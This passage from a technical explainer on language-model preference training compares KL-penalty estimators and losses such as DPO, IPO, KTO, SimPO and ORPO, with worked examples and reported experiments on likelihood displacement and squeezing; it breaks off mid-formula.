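The average pull of 0.68 in the table is also misleading, because it comes almost entirely from rare samples. At the far policy, 85% of groups of eight answers contain only B, and their average pull on B's logit is 0.01. When A does appear, its weight is −49, compared with −3.9 for the intended gradient. With *k*₃, the penalty is weak in most updates and very large in a few.

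The placement also matters for long answers because programs usually add the loss term token by token, which ignores each token's effect on the divergence of later ones. Tang and Munos show that even *k*₂ then gives only part of the gradient. Subtracting the sum of *k*₁ over the whole answer from its reward includes the effect on later tokens.

### Tests of the estimators

Tang and Munos trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. Putting *k*₃ in the loss gave similar rewards to using the correct gradient at the same divergence, probably because the policy stayed close to the starting model, where the two KL divergences are nearly equal. The results differed clearly when they distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into the smaller one, which begins far from its target. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, and its whole-answer version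 did so fastest, while *k*₃ made little progress.

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO and a much stronger penalty, β = 0.5. The table shows average scores in percent on mathematics and on three general benchmarks:

| Penalty in the loss | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
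| None | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| *k*₁ | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| *k*₂ | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| *k*₃ | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

As the derivation predicts, *k*₁ made little difference. *k*₂ kept the policy closer to the starting model than *k*₃ did, and the resulting policy scored slightly worse. But the starting model was a poor one to stay close to, because a strong penalty preserves its failures along with everything else. The smaller starting model scored 3.5% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test on which guessing yields about 25%, so it was probably failing to answer in the required format.

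Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared *k*₁ and *k*₃ in both positions, using RLOO on fresh answers and values of β from 0.05 to 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics. *k*₃ in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β, and *k*₁ in the loss made several runs unstable. The other two combinations were stable. At β = 0.05, *k*₁ in the reward beat *k*₃ in the loss by these relative margins:

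| Model | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues recommend *k*₁ in the reward as the default. The derivation supports this, but the size of the advantage is less certain. Equal values of β don't mean equally strong penalties, and both methods did worse as β increased, so part of the gap may come from *k*₃ constraining the policy more. Comparing the methods at equal divergence, as Tang and Munos did, avoids this problem.

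All these derivations assume that the answers were sampled from the current policy. With answers from an earlier policy, the penalty needs an importance ratio, just as the reward does. If the penalty is part of the reward, PPO's ratio already applies to it, but Liu and colleagues found that programs that add the penalty as a separate loss term commonly leave the ratio out. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise find that GRPO's penalty has a biased gradient on answers from an earlier policy, and they derive the weights that each version of the penalty needs.

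### Training without a penalty

Lambert writes that KL penalties became less common as developers moved from preferences to verifiable rewards, and that many projects training reasoning models turn them off entirely. DAPO is a prominent example. A reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data, which is a reason to stay near the starting model. However, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites an early finding that, at a given distance from the starting model, training with the penalty gained no more true reward than training without it. A program that compares final answers has less trouble with unfamiliar text. Reasoning models also need room to change, and the penalty adds up over long answers. If the log-ratio averages 0.001 per token over 10,000 tokens, the total is 10, and at β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.5, which cancels half of a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Leaving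 out the penalty also avoids running the frozen starting model on every answer.

In theory, dropping the penalty can reduce diversity, because every mixture of correct answers then has the same average reward and chance can decide which ones survive. With even a tiny β, the best policy keeps correct answers in their original proportions. In practice, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *The Choice of Divergence* that training on verifiable rewards often lowers pass@*k* while raising pass@1, and argue that researchers have neglected alternatives to the reverse KL. The forward KL alone seems unlikely to prevent the drop in pass@*k*. GX-Chen and colleagues find that it also tends to produce concentrated target distributions when β is small, and its optimum leaves the ratio between equally rewarded answers unchanged.

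There is little evidence that the penalty prevents much forgetting in short runs. Models trained with GRPO usually forgot little without it in Chen and colleagues' experiments and in *RL's Razor*. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the models trained without a penalty had the best general scores, although the format problem makes that comparison less informative.

The penalty's clearest benefit is that it keeps training stable when the answers come from an earlier version of the model. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles, using answers generated by versions up to 5, 10 or 20 steps old. Training became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with one at β = 0.005, whether it was *k*₁ in the reward or *k*₃ in the loss. The same happened with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at a delay of 10 steps.

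ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the starting model in it with a copy of the current policy. Liu and colleagues credit these resets with avoiding the loss of performance that led others to drop the penalty. The closed form shows that resets help by weakening the penalty relative to the original model. If training with β = 1 reaches its optimum and restarts from there, the second optimum multiplies B's probability by 2.72 again before rescaling. The result is (0.17, 0.76, 0.07), the same policy as one round with β = 0.5. With enough resets, the penalty limits only how fast the policy moves away from the original model.

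## Training on preference pairs without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward model and the reinforcement learning that follows it with a single loss on the policy. The method, DPO, trains on a fixed set of preference pairs without sampling answers.

### Deriving DPO

Under a KL penalty, the best policy is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and divided by a total, *Z*. That formula gives the policy when the reward is known. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

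$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

*Z* is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a real model. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other removes *Z*:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

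In the worked example with β = 1, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13. The logarithms of the ratios of these probabilities to the starting model's are −0.42, 0.58 and −0.42. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 0, each reduced by log *Z* = 0.42, so the differences between the rewards are unchanged.

The formula now contains only policies. Replacing π\* with the policy in training, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's choice, produces the DPO loss:

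$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the network's output. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the *implicit reward*, and it can score answers just as a separate reward model does. They prove that any reward can be put in this form by adding a constant for each prompt, and that only one constant per prompt works.

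The derivation assumes that β is positive, that the starting model gives every answer nonzero probability, and that the policy is flexible enough to represent π\*. It also assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward, and that there are enough comparisons, covering all the answers, to determine that reward. If all this holds, minimising the DPO loss gives the same policy as a perfect reward model followed by perfect reinforcement learning.

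Real data fall short of these conditions. Raters who disagree distort the implicit reward as they distort an ordinary one. If a dataset compares only A with B, the loss doesn't depend on how often the policy gives C. Rafailov and colleagues recommend collecting the pairs from the starting model. When using pairs from elsewhere, they first fine-tune that model on the preferred answers to bring it closer to the data.

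### Reading the gradient

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A step against the gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−β*h*) is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected answer is the better one, so pairs that the policy ranks badly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

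Suppose an annotator prefers B to A, β is 0.1, and the policy still equals the starting model. Then *h* is 0 and the loss is ln 2 = 0.693, whatever the probabilities are. The weight is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The gradients of log π(B) and log π(A) are (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) and (0.5, −0.3, −0.2), and their difference is (−1, 1, 0). The step changes the logits in proportion to (−0.05, 0.05, 0), which raises B's logit, lowers A's and leaves C's unchanged. In a real model, the step also affects other answers, and even the preferred answer can become less likely.

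The weight shrinks slowly. It falls from 0.05 to 0.01 only when *h* reaches 22, which means that the ratio of B's probability to A's has grown by a factor of more than three billion. If both answers are 500 tokens long, this takes an average change of only about 2% in each token's probability, upwards in B and downwards in A.

### Near-certain preferences and IPO

If every annotator prefers B to A, the DPO loss keeps falling as *h* grows. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that the KL penalty then has no effect at the optimum, because the best policy never gives A, whatever the value of β. Small samples are often unanimous even when annotators as a whole are not. If 80% of annotators would choose B, three labels will all favor B about half the time.

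A reward model has the same loss, but in practice regularisation keeps its scores finite, and the penalty in the later reinforcement learning stage then still works. DPO has no such intermediate step. Stopping early helps, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wanted a loss whose minimum was itself moderate. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the unbounded Bradley–Terry reward with a win rate, which lies between 0 and 1. The resulting loss is a square:

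$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β = 0.1 the target for *h* is 5, and the gradient reverses if *h* goes beyond it. When labels disagree, they pull towards +5 and −5, and *h* settles in between. If the data contain only comparisons of A and B, the ratio of B's probability to A's ends up multiplied by:

| Annotators who prefer B | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
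| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 69% | 3,000 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 100% | No limit | 148 |

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) observes that the fixed target pushes too hard on pairs of similar quality and too little on pairs where one answer is far better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) stresses that the target is also measured from the starting model, so a perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the policy ranks the two answers correctly. With β = 1 the target is 0.5, and since A starts out 1.67 times as likely as B, a policy with zero loss still gives A slightly more often than B, the preferred answer.

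*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the broader objection that IPO controls only the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, not the policy's distance from the starting model. A policy that refuses 99% of the time can have zero IPO loss on the pair A and B. DPO doesn't control this distance either.

### Single labels and KTO

Many products collect approval or disapproval of single answers, not comparisons. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such labels. They named it after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less. If *s* is log(π/π_ref) for one answer, the loss is

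$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\lambda\,\big[1-\sigma(\pm\beta(s-z_0))\big]$$

with a plus sign for good answers and a minus sign for bad ones. The reference point *z*₀ is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. Good and bad answers can have different values of λ, which lets developers compensate when one label is much rarer.

KTO's gradient is largest when an answer's score is near the reference point and shrinks as the score moves away in either direction. A good answer with β(*s* − *z*₀) = −4 gets about a fourteenth of the weight it would get at zero, whereas DPO gives nearly its maximum weight to a pair with β*h* = −4. The examples that the policy contradicts most therefore have little effect on training with KTO. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but the policy also learns little from some hard cases.

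Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into single answers and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. An offline version of PPO with rewards of +1 and −1 did as well as DPO on every model they tested except the largest, Llama 30B. They used the same values for the training settings the methods share, so these results don't show how the methods compare when each uses its best settings.

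### Doing without the starting model

DPO's implicit reward measures change, not probability. If training moves the policy from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), the implicit reward ranks B above A, yet the policy still gives A more often. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that this mismatch is frequent in DPO. *SimPO* (2024) removes it by using the policy's own log-probability as the reward. It divides by the number of tokens *n*, because a long answer would otherwise score badly merely for being long, and it demands a margin γ:

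$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\big),\qquad a=\frac{1}{n}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

A and B each have seven tokens, counting the end marker, so their average log-probabilities per token are −0.099 and −0.172. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the loss is 1.42. The size of SimPO's first step depends on the pair, unlike DPO's, and is larger here because the policy gives the wrong answer the higher average.

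Without a starting model, nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to where it began. The two settings are also hard to choose, so *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces them with a single threshold taken from the distribution of reward gaps before training. The memory saved is less important than it seems, because *SimPO* notes that DPO needs no more memory if the program runs the starting model separately.

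Developers can also average the log-probabilities over tokens and keep the starting model as the reference. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses this version of DPO with β = 5 for nearly all its models. For 500-token answers, this has the same effect as β = 0.01 in the original DPO loss, so values of β are only comparable within one method.

*ORPO* (2024) drops the separate supervised stage as well. Cross-entropy on the preferred answer teaches the policy what to write but says nothing about the rejected one, so ORPO adds a term that compares their odds. If *p* = exp(*a*) is the average token probability, the loss is

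$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma(o_w-o_l),\qquad o=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

*ORPO* uses odds rather than plain probabilities because this suppresses rejected answers less severely. To lower A's log-odds by 1, training must reduce its average token probability from 0.91 to 0.78. To lower the log-probability by 1, training would have to reduce it to 0.33, which could damage a model that is still learning to write answers at all.

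The table lists the weight that each loss puts on ∇log π for an answer. The last column gives this weight for B and A at the start of training, with β = 0.1 for the first three losses, β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO, and λ = 1.

| Method | Loss | Data needed | Gradient weight | B and A at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | Pairs, starting model | $\pm\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ | ±0.05 |
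| IPO | $(h-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ | Pairs, starting model | $\pm(\frac{1}{\beta}-2h)$ | ±10 |
| KTO | $\lambda[1-\sigma(\pm\beta(s-z_0))]$ | Answers marked good or bad, starting model | $\pm\lambda\beta\,\sigma'(\beta(s-z_0))$ | ±0.025 |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(a_w-a_l)-\gamma)$ | Pairs | $\pm\frac{\beta}{n}\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta(a_w-a_l))$ | ±0.22 |
| ORPO | $-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma(o_w-o_l)$ | Pairs | $+\frac{1}{n}\big[1+\frac{\lambda\sigma(o_l-o_w)}{1-p_w}\big]$ and $-\frac{\lambda}{n}\,\frac{\sigma(o_l-o_w)}{1-p_l}$ | +0.72 and −0.97 |

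Here σ′ is the slope of σ. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, so the overall size of the weights matters less than it appears to. The main difference between the losses is how the weight changes as the margin between the two answers grows.

### Fresh pairs and the policy gradient

Nothing in these losses requires old data. In online DPO, the current policy writes both answers, a judge picks one, and the program takes a step on the new pair. Suppose the judge always prefers B to A or C and chooses at random between those two. With the policy still at the starting model, 30% of the pairs consist of A and B, and 12% of B and C. The remaining pairs cancel on average or contain the same answer twice. The average step is

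$$0.05\times\big[0.30\,(-1,1,0)+0.12\,(0,1,-1)\big]=(-0.015,\ 0.021,\ -0.006)$$

This is a tenth of the gradient of the pass rate, (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06). The two gradients are proportional because RLOO with two answers per prompt also raises one answer and lowers the other by the same amount, and the first online DPO step is the RLOO step multiplied by β. For a general judge, the reward in this policy gradient is an answer's win rate against the current policy.

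The two methods separate once the policy has moved. If the judge prefers the first answer of a pair with probability *p*, and *h* is the margin of the first over the second, the average DPO weight is

$$\beta\,\big[p-\sigma(\beta h)\big]$$

which is the judge's preference minus the prediction of the implicit reward. The step vanishes when they agree, so the KL penalty is built into the weight and the program doesn't subtract it separately. DPO on a fixed dataset uses the same weights, but the pairs stay the same however much the policy changes.

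Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LaViDa-R1* that online DPO, GRPO and supervised fine-tuning share a form, which lets a program mix them in a single batch. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), IPO on fresh pairs is equivalent to Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues proposed for the game between two policies described earlier.

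### Comparisons with tuned settings

Papers that introduce a loss nearly always report that it beats DPO. Some of these results are now widely accepted. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), for example, assume in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that SimPO outperforms DPO and ask why. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested such claims by tuning every method. They gave every method a supervised stage, added a β to those that lacked one, and for most tried at least six values of β with up to four learning rates.

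They divide the losses into pairwise ones, which depend on the difference between two answers' scores, and pointwise ones, which push each score up or down separately. KTO wasn't among the eight they tested, but APO-Zero is very close to it. On a pair of answers, it is KTO's loss with *z*₀ = 0 and equal weights. The table shows win rates on summaries and on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, all in percent:

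| Loss | Type | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | ArenaHard, Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | – | 35.6 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
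| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

No pairwise loss is consistently best. SimPO leads on ArenaHard, where the margins of error are about 2 points, but comes last of the four in mathematics. On ArenaHard, and in mathematics with the larger model, however, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one. The same was true with Mistral 7B, and it remained true for Llama 3.1 8B when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best settings.

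They suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt together, which is wasteful because it doesn't change the ranking. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones neither kind of loss improves the model much, so the difference would appear only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. This explanation fits the table, but the direct support for it comes mainly from small artificial experiments.

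On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four pointwise losses did best at the lowest learning rate in the search, and DPO and IPO did best at the highest. Better settings for both groups may lie outside that range, so the gap between them could grow or shrink with a wider search.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also conclude that the score inside the loss, such as a log-ratio or log-odds, is secondary. That holds for the scores in the table, but not for every score. A pairwise loss using a score based on the forward KL divergence reached only 28.4% with Qwen2.5-14B, well below all four pointwise losses. A poor score can therefore make more difference than the choice between pairwise and pointwise training.

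ORPO's single stage turned out to be a disadvantage. Its odds term already contains the cross-entropy on the preferred answer, so the separate cross-entropy term is partly redundant. On AlpacaEval 2, another chat benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B had a length-corrected win rate of 14.8% with the original single-stage method. Supervised fine-tuning followed by training on the odds term alone raised this to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%.

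### Loss, tuning and data

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) kept the loss fixed and varied the learning rate and β on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's improvement over the supervised model was 176 points, but the worst settings left the model worse than before DPO training.

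Elo points allow a rough comparison between the effects of tuning and the choice of loss. Converted to Elo points in the usual way, the ArenaHard results above put SimPO 27 points ahead of DPO, and the best of the eight losses 98 points ahead of the worst. The models and benchmarks differ, and any developer who tests a model would reject the worst settings. Even so, a developer who already uses DPO probably has more to gain from tuning it than from switching to another pairwise loss.

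*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports win rates of 52% to 65% for six newer variants against one DPO run. The highest rate corresponds to about 105 Elo points, a difference that changing DPO's own settings can easily produce. Each comparison used a single random seed, and the interval for the weakest variant runs from 46% to 59%.

Settings that work well for one model or dataset are hard to reuse for another. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the best learning rate rose between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then fell as the models grew, and settings chosen for one preference dataset didn't reliably suit another. *When Data is the Algorithm* compares datasets while holding each model's DPO settings fixed, so a dataset could look poor merely because the settings didn't suit it.

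The data clearly matter, though their effect is harder to isolate. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat experiment, training on the preference pairs raised the ArenaHard score by 10.9 points with the worst loss and 18.9 with the best, so even the smallest gain exceeded the 8-point gap between the two losses. Only 10% of the supervised data, about 21,000 conversations, was enough to reach at least 95% of the final performance on AlpacaEval 2.

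Validation loss is a poor guide for choosing settings. Mahadik and colleagues rated each choice from 0 for the best available settings to 1 for the worst, and choosing the settings with the lowest validation loss scored 0.62 on average for chat quality. With the smallest model, the settings with the lowest validation loss were the worst ones. The best choice also depends on the goal. At 4 billion parameters, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ was best for chat, and one five times higher was best for fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning. Chat benchmarks ranked the settings more consistently, and checkpoints from the first 20–30% of training gave a useful ranking, so developers can drop most of the bad settings early.

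## Side effects of preference losses on other answers

A pairwise loss such as DPO's depends only on how the ratio between two answers' probabilities has changed. It doesn't determine how probable either answer should be, or what happens to answers outside the pair. Suppose an annotator in the worked example prefers B to A, and training raises B's logit by 0.1 and lowers A's by 0.1. The probabilities of A, B and C go from 0.500, 0.300 and 0.200 to 0.460, 0.337 and 0.203. The refusal, C, becomes slightly more likely although it is in no pair, because A loses more probability than B gains. C could gain far more without changing the loss, as long as the ratio of B's probability to A's stayed the same.

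### Likelihood displacement

Preference training often makes even the preferred answers less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*, and define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the loss improves. It couldn't happen in the example above, because raising B's logit and lowering A's by the same amount always makes B more probable. But answers in a real model share parameters. Suppose that a single number *f* measures how strongly the model leans towards naming a city, and that it adds 2*f* to A's logit, *f* to B's and −2*f* to C's. Lowering *f* improves B's position relative to A, so that is what training does:

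| Change in *f* | A (fluent, wrong) | B (correct) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| −0.1 | 0.443 | 0.293 | 0.264 |
| −1 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.892 |

The loss falls at every step, and the model ends up refusing.

Language models have many such shared features. To compute a token's logit, the model multiplies its internal representation of the text so far, called a hidden embedding, by that token's vector. Razin and colleagues show that training on a preference moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and training raises the logits of tokens whose vectors align with the remaining difference, which can have little to do with the preferred token.

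In one experiment, researchers trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained. A drop in the preferred answer's probability can also be harmless. When they trained the same model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were other spellings of "yes".

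For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts the fall. If *s_w* and *s_l* are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=s_w\cdot s_l-\|s_w\|^2$$

With *s_w* = (2, 0), a rejected answer with *s_l* = (3, 0) scores 2, and one with *s_l* = (0, 3) scores −4. Razin and colleagues trained models on 512-pair groups with different scores. The preferred answers' log-probability rose in the groups with the lowest scores and fell further as scores increased in the others. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall.

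Displacement made chat models refuse unsafe requests much less often in an experiment meant to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and the label favoured a refusal over a harmful answer. The models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B.

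Some displacement is to be expected, however. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of preferred answers. The argument works if earlier supervised training has made the starting model exactly match the distribution of preferred answers. The average of log(π/π_ref) over those answers is then −*D*_KL(π_ref‖π), which is never positive, so any change to the policy, even an improvement, lowers their average log-probability. But the argument doesn't explain why the lost probability should go to answers with the opposite meaning.

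### The squeezing effect

Lowering an answer's probability has a side effect of its own. A gradient step that lowers log π(*y_l*) changes the logits in proportion to

$$\Delta z_l=-(1-\pi_l),\qquad \Delta z_i=\pi_i\ \text{ for every other answer}$$

so the answers that are already likely get the largest boost. Suppose that the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, and that training pushes down only C. One large step changes the logits by 0.69, 0.30 and −0.99, and the new probabilities are 0.771, 0.227 and 0.002. The correct answer has lost about a quarter of its probability, and the false one has gained. If C had started at 0.2, as in the original example, B would have risen slightly, to 0.307.

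Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the *squeezing effect*. It is strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely and the policy concentrates its probability on a few options, as pretrained models usually do. DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer. Where the preceding text is the same for both answers, the π*ᵢ* terms from the two pushes cancel. After the answers diverge, their tokens have different contexts, so the terms no longer cancel exactly.

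To test this, Ren and Sutherland trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer. During DPO, almost all of these fell, including those of rephrased preferred answers. The exception was the text made up of the model's own top choice at each position. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a larger gain than supervised fine-tuning produced for the preferred answers. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may explain why some models start repeating phrases after DPO.

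Their account also gives a reason to prefer fresh pairs. Answers in a fixed dataset often come from people or other models, so the policy may assign them very low probability, while answers it has just sampled tend to be more probable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that process images and text, where rejected answers that are too easy to rule out cause squeezing. The loss on such pairs is small, but DPO often doesn't reduce their gradient enough. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

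*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same phenomenon. They overlap, but distinguishing them seems useful because squeezing moves probability to whatever was already most likely, while displacement through similar embeddings can move it to a previously rare answer.

### Remedies

Razin and colleagues compared several remedies in their refusal experiment. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores made the models refuse more often than before training. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. The discarded pairs mostly contained two refusals or two harmful answers. Filtering takes little compute, since it needs only one pass of the model over the data, but it discards at least 85% of the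 labels, which wastes a lot of work if people wrote them.

Adding a cross-entropy term on the preferred answer, −α log π(*y_w*), also prevented the drop in refusals, but it raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. The example with the shared feature *f* shows how the two terms can conflict. At the start, cross-entropy on B pulls *f* up with strength 0.1α, while DPO with β = 0.1 pulls it down with strength 0.05. With α = 0.1, the pulls balance when B has fallen to about 0.29 and refusals have risen to 0.30, which prevents the collapse. With α = 1, *f* rises instead, and A becomes more likely relative to B. A real model has more freedom to satisfy both terms, but a large α still makes training more like ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

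Limiting the margin between the two answers does not always prevent displacement, since both probabilities can fall while their ratio stays moderate. Razin and colleagues observed displacement even with IPO, which trains toward a finite margin. Other methods directly limit how strongly training pushes down the rejected answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* uses prior knowledge to soften this push and reports much less squeezing. The sharpness-aware method computes each gradient at nearby parameters where the loss is higher, which discourages movement in the sharply curved directions where squeezing grows fastest.

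Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer improbable when DPO pushes their probability down. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained only on the preferred answers. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six passes, the figures were 67% and 54%.

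Removing the part of DPO that lowers the probability of rejected answers would probably be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates this part from the part that raises the probability of preferred answers. Early in training, the lowering part hindered progress on unfamiliar data, but later it helped. The paper suggests this part may be one reason DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

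### When the two routes lead to different policies

Even without these side effects, DPO on fixed pairs may not produce the same policy as training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods are equivalent for any amount of data, provided that the optimiser is perfect and the policy and the reward model can express the same rewards. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it. Any advantage of training a reward model first must therefore come from a failure of those assumptions.

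One assumption is that the policy can express the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when it can't, DPO finds the closest reward the policy can express, and which reward is closest depends on which pairs appear most often in the dataset. The paper's example has three answers, which can be matched to A, B and C here. The true rewards are 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for A, and all three answers start equally likely. The policy has one parameter θ, which raises C's logit and lowers B's by the same amount.

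If most of the pairs compare C with A, the labels favour the refusal over the falsehood, so DPO raises θ, which also makes the correct answer, B, less likely. At θ = 0.5, B's probability has fallen from 0.33 to 0.19 and the average reward from 1 to 0.88. If most of the pairs compare B with C, θ falls, and at θ = −0.5 the average reward is 1.20. The labels are correct in both cases, so unlimited data and perfect optimisation don't help. With a reward model that had learned the three rewards, reinforcement learning would lower θ whichever pairs were most common.

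Gopalan and colleagues' method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ for each answer in the training data:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta h+\delta_w-\delta_l\big)+\text{penalty}$$

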